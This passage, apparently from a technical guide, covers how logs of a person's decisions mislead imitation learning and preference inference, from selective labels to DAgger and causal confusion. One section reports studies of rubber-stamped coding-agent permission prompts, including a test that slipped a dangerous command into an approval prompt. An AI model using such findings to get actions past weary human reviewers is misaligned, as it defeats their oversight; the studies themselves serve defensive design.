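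Averages over all requests need a correction. *Inverse-probability weighting* gives each entry a weight of 1 divided by the chance that a case of its kind was logged. Each small request gets a weight of 10 and each large one a weight of 1, which restores the 600 approvals in 1,000. The same correction applies when the charity tests a copy. If the copy agrees with the manager on 90 percent of small requests and 75 percent of large ones, its overall agreement on the log is 77 percent before weighting and 84 percent after. Weighting also helps in training when the rule is too simple to fit both kinds of request well, because the fit would otherwise favor the large ones.

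Weighting makes estimates less precise. The usual formula for the effective number of entries is (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights), which here gives 1,000²/6,400, or about 156. For estimating an overall average, the 460 entries give roughly the same precision as 156 drawn evenly. If the assistant logs no small requests at all, their chance of being logged is zero and their weight, 1/0, is undefined. The copy will still answer small requests by extending whatever pattern it found among large ones.

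Selection on the decision itself does more damage. Imagine that the assistant logs every approval but only half of the refusals, because refused applications often go straight into the bin. Then

logged odds of approval = true odds × (share of approvals logged)/(share of refusals logged)

so the odds double. Borderline requests that the manager approves 40 percent of the time will show a 57 percent approval rate in the log, and a copy that picks the likelier decision will approve all of them. If the charity knows how many refusals went missing, it can give each remaining refusal a weight of 2. If nobody kept any, the log can't reveal what she turns down.

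Selection is harder to correct when it depends on a fact the log doesn't record. For example, the manager may handle requests by telephone when she knows the group, nearly always saying yes, and nobody logs the calls. The log then mostly contains groups she knows less well, so among groups with the same paper record, the copy will be stricter than she is. The charity can't calculate weights to correct for this, because the chance of being logged depends on whether she knew the group, and the log doesn't record that.

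The form also offers only "approve" and "refuse", so the manager couldn't record the conditional grant she might have preferred for the food bank's freezer. If she would attach a condition to 100 requests but has to approve 30 of them and refuse 70, the copy will treat those 70 as projects she doesn't want. Adding a third option fixes this for future requests. The charity should also record which options were open to her, because refusing £9,000 with £2,000 left in the budget is a different choice from refusing it with £90,000 left.

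### Outcomes known only for approved requests

A copy can learn to predict decisions without any data on outcomes. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that the difficulty arises in predicting or checking outcomes. The person's decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees, which is called the *selective labels* problem. The charity, for example, sees outcomes only for the projects it funded.

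In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the problem as a consultant to a company that made very small loans. When the company's AI system would have rejected a loan that the loan officers approved, he could check its judgment against whether the borrower repaid. He could not do this when the system would have approved a loan that the officers rejected, because there was no repayment record.

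In such cases an evaluator can still calculate a range for the copy's success rate. Suppose a copy approves 600 requests. The manager approved 570 of them, and 456 of those projects succeeded. The manager refused the other 30, so their outcomes are unknown. The copy's success rate is 76 percent if all 30 would have failed and 81 percent if all would have succeeded. D'Amour explains that the range's width depends on how many cases the person refused and the system would accept. The range narrows if two human policies run side by side in a randomized trial, since some outcomes that would be hidden under one policy can be observed under the other. A charity with one manager could instead fund 10 of its 400 refused requests by lottery and give each a weight of 40, though 10 outcomes would give only a rough estimate and the money might be wasted.

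De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest an easier remedy. When experts almost always refuse a certain kind of case, the researchers assume the experts are right and record the bad outcome they predicted. They use weighting for the other cases. They tested this on 83,311 reports about 47,305 children made to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county learned whether a child was later removed from home only if a call worker had sent the report for investigation. On the real data, the remedy made almost no difference to overall accuracy because workers rejected few reports with near certainty. It helped a lot on partly artificial data, but the researchers had built in the assumption that confident rejections were correct. The selectors at St George's were also consistent, so a charity that used this remedy would risk recording a shared prejudice as fact.

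Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study a related question: how accuracy trades off against fairness between two groups. An exact answer requires that whether an outcome is observed depends only on recorded attributes, and that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. Without those conditions, they can give only ranges. Even then, for some measures of accuracy and fairness, if the data rule out the current system as one of the best available, they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were.

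### Facts the manager knew and the log lacks

A decision log that omits facts the decision-maker used can make good judgment look erratic. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who give Treatment A to the 25 percent of patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B to the rest. The dataset omits blood pressure, so someone inferring the doctors' preferences from it might conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. A model trained to copy the doctors' choices would give everyone B if it always picked the more likely treatment. It would match the doctors 75 percent of the time but mistreat every patient with low blood pressure.

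Benac and colleagues ask how much hidden information would be needed to make the recorded decisions look nearly optimal. They first infer a reward function from the recorded facts alone, then hold it fixed and search for the smallest adjustments for each patient that make the predicted treatments match the real ones. They tested the method by hiding facts from a simulated cancer dataset and from real intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. The table's last column gives the average size of the adjustments, which can be compared only within each dataset.

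| Data | Facts the method could see | Treatments matched before adjustment | Size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer simulator | All but one weak predictor | 93.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | Time only | 87.9% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded facts | 63.2% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 13.56 |
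| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 13.66 |

The adjustments grew when the researchers hid useful facts and hardly changed when they hid weak ones, as they should. With the adjustments, the method matched about 90 percent of the intensive-care treatments, but this figure doesn't measure how well it would predict new ones, because the adjustments were fitted to those same decisions. They would also treat a tired doctor's mistake the same way as a fact the doctor knew but the record left out. Benac and colleagues deliberately assume that the doctors were close to optimal, so the method estimates how much information must be missing if the doctors were right. It would treat the manager's haste in refusing request 743 on the Friday before Christmas as if it were hidden knowledge.

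Some missing facts do more harm than others. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a system that learns to drive from drone footage. The human driver reacts to the tail light of the car in front, which the drone can't see. In the paper's simplified version, the driver combines the position of the cars with the state of the light and always makes the right choice. In the footage, those choices look like coin tosses, so a system that reproduces the recorded behavior perfectly also chooses at random and is right half the time.

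They prove when this can be avoided. Cloning achieves the expert's results if the copy sees everything that directly influenced the decision and no hidden cause links the decision to anything else. It can also succeed with less. What it needs is a set of recorded facts that accounts for every connection between the decision and the outcome, apart from the effect of the decision itself. If all one has is a diagram of what causes what, this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. (The figures in the data sometimes make imitation possible where the diagram alone does not.)

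One of the manager's hidden reasons, the Christmas rush, made her refuse more requests but has no bearing on whether a freezer gets used. A copy that approves each kind of request with the same probability as she does will disagree with her on many individual requests, but the projects it approves will succeed as often as hers. Another hidden reason, the news that an applicant's treasurer has resigned, affects both her decision and the project's chances. Without that news, or a recorded fact that stands in for it, no copy is guaranteed to match her results.

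More data of the same kind won't supply the missing fact, and adding a recorded field can make the copy worse, as it did in one driving simulation. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents a method for decisions made in sequence that uses the earlier history to correct for hidden causes, both facts that only the expert saw and noise that nobody saw. The method beat earlier ones on simulated control tasks. A simpler remedy for the grants office is to have the manager write down anything she relied on that isn't on the form.

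### Approvals without reading

A log can contain the right cases and facts and still include decisions made without any judgment. Suppose the manager clicks "approve" on 70 percent of requests without reading them and reads the other 30 percent carefully. When she reads, she approves 10 percent of bad requests and 95 percent of good ones. In the log, she will have approved 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 73 percent of the bad requests.

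| | Bad requests | Good requests |
|---|---|---|
| Approved when she reads | 10% | 95% |
| Approved in the log | 73% | 98.5% |
| Refused when she reads | 90% | 5% |
| Refused in the log | 27% | 1.5% |

A copy that picks the likelier decision will approve every request, including the bad ones. The charity could try to subtract the automatic approvals. If a is the share she approves without reading, her approval rate on the requests she reads is (logged rate − a)/(1 − a), which gives the correct 10 percent when a is 0.70. But a guess of 0.65 would give 23 percent, and a guess of 0.72 would give 4 percent.

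The refusals are more useful. When she reads requests, she refuses bad ones 18 times as often as good ones. The log shows the same ratio, because approving some requests without reading them reduces both refusal rates by the same factor. A copy can therefore still rank requests by how likely she is to refuse them, and the charity can choose a stricter cut-off than 50 percent. This stops working if she is more likely to read requests that look suspicious at a glance.

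The best figures on careless approval come from coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many ask the user for permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97 percent of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93 percent. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, so they don't approve everything.

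Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they knew was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. These figures probably overstate the carelessness of ordinary users, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic check. The drop from 17 to 5 percent is consistent with fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been approving them fastest from the start.

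What an approval reveals about a user's judgment also depends on what the prompt displayed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it gave a command without its effect. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line, which is far less informative than a preview of changes or a summary of the plan. A user who approves "python3 setup.py" allows whatever that script contains, but a log that stores the full script next to the word "approved" would suggest that the user had judged its contents.

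Some logged actions had no human decision behind them. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have either told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands or used a mode that skips permission prompts, and that 25 percent of interactive sessions start in that mode. A log that marks the resulting actions as approved records one choice of setting as many separate judgments. An approval log may also miss other ways that users exercise control. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Their interruptions are probably better evidence of what they want than their approvals.

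A long run of approvals can have causes other than growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Defaults create the same ambiguity. If the charity's software records a refusal whenever a request goes 60 days without an answer, the log will mix refusals the manager chose with refusals caused by her backlog.

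### Suggestions shown first

If the manager sees the copy's suggestion before she decides, the charity can no longer fairly measure how often the two agree. Suppose the copy would match her decision on 80 percent of requests when she decides alone, but she accepts its suggestion without thought on half of all requests. Measured agreement will then be 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.80 = 90 percent, even though the copy hasn't improved. In half the cases where she would have disagreed, the log will also record the copy's suggestion as her own decision, and the next version will learn from it.

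Asking the manager whether the copy's suggestions sway her may not reveal their influence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants ranked options and then discussed them with an AI system that used established persuasive techniques. Without personalization, 26.7 percent reconsidered their rankings. Tailoring the system to the participant's context changed decisions further, but the researchers detected no change in how participants rated the system. A manager could therefore follow the copy more often while honestly reporting that she finds it no more persuasive than before.

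The remedy is to record her answer before she sees the suggestion. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, did this in an experiment with blurred photographs. Participants first chose what each picture showed, then saw the AI system's answer and could switch to it, so the data separate each person's own judgment from the final one. Almog also cites evidence that people adopt advice more often when they get it before forming a view. If answering every request twice takes too long, the software could hide the suggestion on a random tenth of requests. With 250 requests a year, that yields only 25 unaided decisions, and an 80 percent agreement rate measured on them has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way.

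### Deciding while someone watches

The manager made her first 1,000 decisions before anyone planned to copy her. If the charity now tells her that her decisions will train a system, she may decide differently.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. They told some participants that their answers would train an AI system to make proposals. In five experiments (each with roughly 200 to 300 people, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*), these participants rejected unfair splits more often, even when it cost them money. They did this whether or not they stood to gain from the training, and continued in a later session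 after learning that the training was over. So telling the manager that the charity has stopped collecting data may not bring back her ordinary decisions.

It isn't clear whether these people were trying to teach. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three further experiments in which participants could earn more by deliberately training the system to accept low offers. They still rejected unfair offers, which looks more like intuition than strategy. Only a few dollars were at stake, and people might be more calculating with larger sums.

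Fear of being judged can make decisions worse. All 220 of Almog's participants had to join a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won a bonus. Half knew that the caller would also compare their use of AI advice with the average, although this didn't affect their pay. This group switched to the AI system's answer 4.5 percentage points less often, and its accuracy was 2.7 points lower. A copy trained on those decisions would learn to undervalue good advice. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026) describes a similar concern about recording children's emergency care. Clinicians who know they are being recorded may avoid unconventional but correct decisions, and a model trained on the recordings would learn "performance rather than practice".

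People can also produce better data when they know someone will learn from it. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) compared people doing a task with people showing someone else how to do it. They theorize that a helpful teacher picks the examples that best rule out wrong interpretations. To teach "even numbers", for instance, 2, 18 and 202 work better than 2, 2 and 2, though both sets are correct.

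In the first experiment, 59 people moved across a grid to one of three goals. Those who were showing a partner where the goal was more often took the route that revealed it early (1.82 times out of 3, against 1.05 for those who were just doing the task). In the second, 58 people crossed colored tiles, some of which lost them points. Demonstrators wandered over the safe colors and revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 for the others. A standard algorithm for inferring preferences learned the tiles' values better from these demonstrations than from the other group's moves, even though its designers had assumed an expert who was just doing the task.

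Behavioral cloning would probably do badly with the same demonstrations, because it would learn the detours as part of the job. The grants office could have this problem if the manager decided some invented requests to teach the copy. She might refuse one application with a late report and approve an otherwise identical one without it, which would teach the copy a lot about late reports. But her approval rate on invented pairs isn't her approval rate on real requests, so the log should mark which decisions she made to teach the copy. The charity could check whether being observed has changed her ordinary decisions by comparing her decisions on similar requests before and after the announcement, allowing for any drift that had already begun.

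### What a better log would hold

Most of these distortions are easier to prevent than to correct. The table describes a fuller entry for the food bank's second request for a freezer, in April 2026.

| What to record | Example | What it helps the charity tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| How the case entered the log | All requests logged | The manager's standards and the assistant's filing habits |
| Who decided | The manager, not a standing rule or a deadline | Decisions and defaults |
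| What was on screen | Application and budget; lease not opened | What she knew and what was merely on file |
| Options offered | Approve, refuse, approve with conditions | A bad project and a good one that needed a condition |
| Suggestion | Copy advised refusal, shown after her first answer | Her judgment and the copy's |
| Time spent | 11 minutes | Reading and clicking |
| Edits | Amount cut from £9,000 to £8,200 | Full agreement and partial agreement |
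| Reason | "Needed, and the price now matches the quote" | Different grounds for the same answer |

If the charity can add only one field, the reason for each decision is a strong candidate. Reasons improved He and colleagues' predictions, while viewing times and other interface data mostly did not. But people can misreport their reasons, and writing them takes time. At two minutes each, writing reasons for all 250 requests in a year would take more than eight hours, while writing them for a random 50 would take less than two hours.

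Time spent is more useful for deciding which entries to trust, though it can mislead there too. Discarding every approval that took less than ten seconds would remove many careless clicks, but also good requests that were obvious at a glance. Because it would remove approvals and no refusals, it would also make the copy too strict, just as losing half the refusals made it too lenient. It is safer to have the manager reread a random 50 of the quick approvals without seeing what she decided. If she reverses 3 of them, the quick approvals are mostly sound and the charity can keep them. If she reverses 20, it should train the copy on the slower decisions and her 50 new ones, weighting each new decision by the number of quick approvals it represents.

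Every added field also makes the manager more aware that someone is watching. Almog's participants changed their behavior because a stranger would spend a minute or two reviewing it. A manager whose employer times her reading has more reason to change hers, for example by leaving applications open while she is away from her desk. The charity could reduce that incentive by keeping the timings out of her performance reviews and telling her so.

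## Why can a copy that did well in tests fail once it acts?

An ordinary test evaluates the copy on cases that arose while the principal was deciding. Once the copy acts, its decisions affect which cases come next, and those cases may be unlike any in the log. This is a form of *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it handles in use.

Suppose the charity starts paying lunch clubs every week for 50 weeks, and the manager decides each Friday whether to release the next payment. She always stops paying when a club's weekly report is missing, so her log contains no club that kept receiving money after missing a report. A copy trained on this log mistakes a blank form for a report in week 8 and pays. In week 9 the club has a missing report but is still being paid, a situation the copy has no examples of. It is therefore more likely to be wrong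 again, and each wrong payment makes the club's file less like any the manager decided on.

### How errors compound

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a copy decides wrongly in a fraction ε of the situations the person meets, the task has T steps, and each step costs at most 1. Then, in the form given by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*,

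cost of the copy ≤ cost of the person + T²ε

With an error rate of ε = 0.01 per step over T = 50 steps, the extra cost can reach 50² × 0.01 = 25, half the largest possible cost. If errors didn't affect later steps, the copy would average only 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 errors.

The extra loss reaches 25 weeks when all the errors fall in the first week. A copy that is wrong half the time in week 1 and never afterward has an average error rate of 1 percent over 50 weeks. If a wrong start ruins all 50 weeks, it loses 0.5 × 50 = 25 weeks on average. A copy with a 1 percent chance of going wrong each week, and no way to recover, has about a 40 percent chance of going wrong at some point and loses 10.9 weeks on average. Both copies would score 99 percent on a test that used the manager's own log.

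Training a copy on more of the same data may not stop it from failing once it acts. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game from a human player's laps. Adding more laps didn't make it fall off the track less often, because the laps were all similar and contained little about recovering from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, a program trained to imitate an expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the training data had no examples of getting unstuck.

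### Having the person label the copy's situations

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The developer first trains a copy on the person's logged decisions, then lets the copy act and records every situation it reaches. The person says what they would have done in each one. The developer adds these answers to the earlier data, trains a new copy on all of it, and repeats the process.

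After enough rounds, the best copy's extra cost is at most about uTε, plus a constant that doesn't grow with T. Here ε is the error rate in situations that the copies themselves reached, and u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the person takes over right afterward. If the manager can correct a wrong payment at a cost of two weeks' money, u is 2 and the main term is 2 × 50 × 0.01 = 1. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over ordinary cloning disappears.

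With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 labeled images each. The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where character accuracy rose from 83.6 to 85.5 percent. In that task, the model's errors could change only one part of its input, the previous letter, so compounding presumably did less damage. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) calls DAgger a standard method. But the kart needed about 15,000 labels, and the manager decides 250 requests a year, so a charity would have to choose carefully which situations to send her.

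### When longer tasks are no harder

Researchers long took the quadratic bound as a reason to avoid plain cloning for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that the length of the task need not matter at all, under these conditions:

- The developer minimizes the log loss, which is the cloning loss used throughout this field, rather than the number of wrong decisions.
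- The family of rules that the developer searches includes the person's actual rule.
- The copy uses the same parameters at every step, so a longer task doesn't require a more complicated rule.
- The total reward for the task can't exceed a fixed limit R, however many steps it takes.

If the person also always decides the same situation the same way, then with probability at least 1 − δ the copy's shortfall in reward is no more than

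8R × log(2|Π|/δ)/n

where |Π| is the number of candidate rules and n is the number of complete tasks in the log. With R = 1, a million candidate rules, 1,000 recorded tasks and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.14, whether each task has 50 steps or 5,000.

The proof considers whole tasks instead of single steps. Until the copy first departs from the person's choices, both have met the same situations, so the chance of any departure during the task is the same whichever of them is acting. The log loss adds up over the whole task, and minimizing it keeps that chance small. Ross and Bagnell's bound is still correct for a given error rate per step, but Foster and colleagues show that when a copy is trained with the log loss, its chance of ever departing from the person's choices need not grow with the length of the task.

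The lunch clubs don't meet the fourth condition, because the loss in each week can be as high as 1, so R is 50. The bound then grows in proportion to T, much like DAgger's. If the manager's decisions are partly random, the number of recorded tasks needed can grow with T², and in the worst case even an interactive method can't avoid this.

In experiments, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks were no harder to imitate in a walking simulation and an Atari game, but were harder in a bracket-matching task, where longer sequences needed a more complicated rule. Later theorists accept the result, and *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) restates it with the limits on reward and complexity. Later work has mostly examined what happens when one of its conditions doesn't hold.

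The manager's log fails the second condition. She uses facts that it doesn't contain, so no rule based on its fields can match her exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that in this case, cloning with the log loss can amplify errors in proportion to the length of the task, even when the family contains a good approximation. Any method that adds up a separate loss for each step has this weakness, including the usual interactive ones.

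In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), Song, Rohatgi and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated robots. Their expert had access to the robot's full state, while the copy had only a few recent observations. As they lengthened the task from 50 to 450 steps, the gap between the copy and the expert grew more with cloning than with DAgger. Foster and colleagues had found that length had little effect on similar tasks when the copy had the same information as the expert.

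Noise causes a different problem if the charity wants the manager's decisions without her random errors. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert who acts at random with probability η at each step. For tasks of T steps, this noise multiplies the number of recorded tasks needed by (1 − η)^−(T + 2) in the worst case. With η = 0.2 and T = 50, the factor is more than 100,000, since only about one task in 70,000 would run to the end without a random action. For a single decision, the factor is about 2. So a copy can remove noise from separate grant decisions with fairly little extra data, but may be unable to remove it from a long chain of them.

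If the same noisy expert labels the situations that the copy reaches, the requirement no longer grows exponentially. Sriraman and colleagues tested this on sums of 31 numbers, with an expert that had a 20 percent chance of going wrong at each step and, once it did, wrote nonsense from then on. Their interactive method reached perfect accuracy. Cloning and two standard interactive methods learned nothing, so asking the expert was not enough by itself. In the successful method, the copy always took its most likely action while practicing.

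When actions lie on a continuous scale, as steering angles do, a copy can't match them exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that naturally settles after a disturbance. Plain cloning avoids this if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations.

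### Fields that echo the decision

A copy can also fail in use because it relied on the wrong field. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a system that learns to drive from video showing the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The system learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded driving very well. On the road, the light stays off until the system brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. If the dashboard had been hidden in the video, the system would have learned to brake based on what was on the road.

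This is *causal confusion*, in which the copy treats an effect of the decision, or something that accompanies it, as the cause. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and others in a realistic driving game, where one copy was also given the car's recent path.

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
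| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

Adding the car's recent path improved the copy's test score but made its driving worse, although the collision counts varied a lot. The path shows what the driver was just doing, and drivers mostly keep doing the same thing. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) explains that a standard copy given the previous action learns to repeat it.

Suppose the manager repeats her previous week's decision on a lunch-club payment 95 percent of the time. A copy that always repeats the previous decision scores 95 percent in tests, where the log supplies the decision she made. In use, it repeats its own previous decision, so it never stops paying a club once it has started.

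The log of her ordinary grants could contain a field like the brake light. Suppose her assistant asks for an applicant's bank details once she decides to approve a request, and the log stores whatever is on file at the end of the year. If 590 of the 600 approved requests have bank details and only 5 of the 400 refused ones do, a copy can agree with her on 985 of 1,000 by checking that field alone. New requests arrive without bank details, so the copy refuses them all. If she would approve 60 percent of them, it agrees with her on only 40 percent. Testing the copy on her latest logged decisions wouldn't reveal the problem, because the log has bank details for those approvals too.

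The charity can prevent this by storing each request as it stood when she opened it. Her previous decision is harder to handle because it may contain useful information. De Haan and colleagues train one network to work with any subset of the fields, then ask the expert about situations where different subsets lead to different actions. This took far fewer answers than DAgger. Where nobody can ask the expert, they let the network act using different subsets and compare the results. A misleading field does no harm while the old pattern holds. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that finds a cup by looking for the bowl that always stood beside it, so it fails when someone moves the bowl.

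### One-off decisions

Ordinary grant requests come from different groups, so a wrong decision on one has little effect on the next, apart from changing how much money remains in the budget. Errors don't compound, so the copy's mistakes stay mostly separate, but it can still alter its future cases by changing what applicants do and what the log contains.

The scoring rule fitted earlier has a cut-off of 35, so a first-time applicant succeeds with any request up to £8,333. The manager's inconsistency made that limit hard for applicants to find, but they can find it easily if a copy always gives the same answer. A new group that wants £12,000 would score 24 and fail. If the group splits the project into two requests for £6,000, each scores 42. The manager would probably notice that both requests were for the same minibus, but a copy that scores each request separately can't detect this and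 would approve both.

Retraining the copy on its own decisions can turn a small error into a larger one. Suppose the log has 20 requests of a kind that the manager would approve 55 percent of the time. By chance she approved only 9, so the copy refuses all such requests. If she decided the next 20, she would approve about 11, and the log would show about 20 approvals in 40. If the copy decides them and its decisions are recorded as hers, the log will show 9 approvals in 40, and the next version will be more confident in the same mistake.

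The copy's measured agreement with the manager would rise at the same time, because some of the test cases would be the copy's own past decisions. Agreement also rises when the manager accepts the copy's suggestions without thought.

DAgger also trains on cases that the copy's actions produced, but the person supplies the answers. The charity could do the same by recording who made each decision, training only on the manager's decisions, and having her decide a random 50 of each year's 250 requests. If she has retired, nobody can supply those answers, and the copy will keep applying the standards she had when she left.

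### What past decisions can guarantee about a new setting

Cases can also change for reasons unrelated to the copy, such as a flood or a new law. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what an observer can then infer from past behavior. It considers an AI agent that always chooses what it believes is best and has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the original setting. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their outcomes, but not its model of how the world works.

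In their example, the agent chooses between two treatments, A and B. Among the 40 percent of patients with a certain blood pressure, B works for everyone and A for half. Then all patients start taking a second drug that sets their blood pressure to that level. Nobody has observed the other 60 percent at this level, so B's overall success rate could be anywhere from 40 to 100 percent and A's anywhere from 20 to 80. The agent could believe either treatment is better, so the observer can't rule out either choice. If more than two thirds of patients had already had that blood pressure, B's lowest possible rate would exceed A's highest, and the observer could be sure the agent wouldn't choose A.

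Bellot and colleagues prove that watching the agent in additional settings can narrow these ranges. But if the observer and the agent know only that something has changed, not how, no amount of past behavior rules out any decision. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) similarly argue that even unlimited demonstrations can't determine what the person would do in situations that never occurred in the old environment, which is a reason to let a copy stop.

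A person is probably harder to predict than this idealized agent, because people make mistakes and often misjudge the effects of their decisions. The manager may favor groups that report on time because punctual reports suggest a group is well run, or because her trustees insist on them. Both reasons lead to the same decisions in ordinary years. But after a flood that destroys several groups' records, she could accept a neighbor's word that a group is well run if that is what she cares about, but not if she is following her trustees' demand for reports. Before she retires, the charity could ask her to decide a few dozen invented flood requests, though her answers would be hypothetical.

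## Can a person's preferences be inferred from their choices?

Inferring a person's preferences from their choices requires an assumption about how those preferences lead to choices. The same decision log can imply opposite preferences under two plausible assumptions.

Trying to infer the manager's preferences can still be worthwhile. A system that inferred them correctly could keep acting on them after a flood, when a model cloned from her past decisions would have few relevant examples. The system might also find better ways to satisfy her preferences than she does.

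Economists infer preferences for similar reasons. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods from economics and machine learning, gives the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Because the tax had varied so little, past behavior gave no direct evidence of what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated what car owners wanted and simulated their choices under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could make most Danes better off, raise revenue and reduce carbon emissions. A team working on Google Maps inferred travelers' preferences among routes from 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Both studies used data from a great many people, but the charity has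 only one manager to learn from.

### What consistent choices prove

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring preferences from purchases, an approach economists now call *revealed preference*. If someone buys one combination of goods when they could have afforded another, they reveal a preference for the one they bought.

A person's purchases can be inconsistent with each other. Suppose the manager has £10,000 each season to spend on lunch sessions and youth-club sessions, and prices change between seasons.

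| | Lunch sessions | Youth sessions | Cost of her choice | Cost of the other season's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 20 at £100 | 40 at £200 | £10,000 | £8,000 |
| Autumn | 40 at £200 | 20 at £100 | £10,000 | £8,000 |

In spring she passed up the combination she chose in autumn, although it would have left her £2,000 for extra sessions. In autumn she passed up the spring combination, although she could have afforded it. No fixed ranking in which more sessions are better than fewer can explain both choices.

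Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a utility function (a numerical score for how much the buyer wants each combination of goods) can explain any finite set of purchases unless they contradict each other in this way, either directly or through a longer cycle of several purchases. The function scores every purchase at least as high as anything else the buyer could have afforded.

Few buyers are perfectly consistent, so economists measure how far they fall short. To compute Afriat's efficiency index, they treat a purchase as preferred only to alternatives that cost no more than a share e of the budget. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. Here it is 0.80, because each rejected combination cost 80 percent of the budget. Roughly, her inconsistency could have wasted a fifth of the money. Economists also count the fewest purchases they must drop to make the rest consistent,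 which here is one of the two. A low efficiency index doesn't prove that she was irrational, since youth sessions may be worth more in spring.

A perfect score on the test shows only that the person chose as if maximizing some quantity. A manager who always funded whichever applicant came first in the alphabet would get one too. The test is also easy to pass when choices seldom overlap. Each request in the grants log appears once, so refusing the freezer and approving the kitchen can't contradict each other. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) points out that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail.

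### Noisy choices and sequences

Since people don't always repeat their own decisions, most current methods assume that a person usually, but not always, picks what they want most. In the standard model, the probability of choosing option a is proportional to

exp(βU(a))

where U(a) is how much the person wants a, and β is how reliably they act on it. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the best option. Machine-learning researchers call this *Boltzmann rationality*. For separate approvals and refusals, fitting it is the same calculation as the logistic regression used in policy capturing. Only the interpretation changes: the score that predicted what the manager does now stands for what she wants.

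Inverse reinforcement learning extends this model to sequences, where a decision also affects what the person faces later. The score for an action then has two parts:

Q(situation, action) = reward now + γ × (expected value of the next situation)

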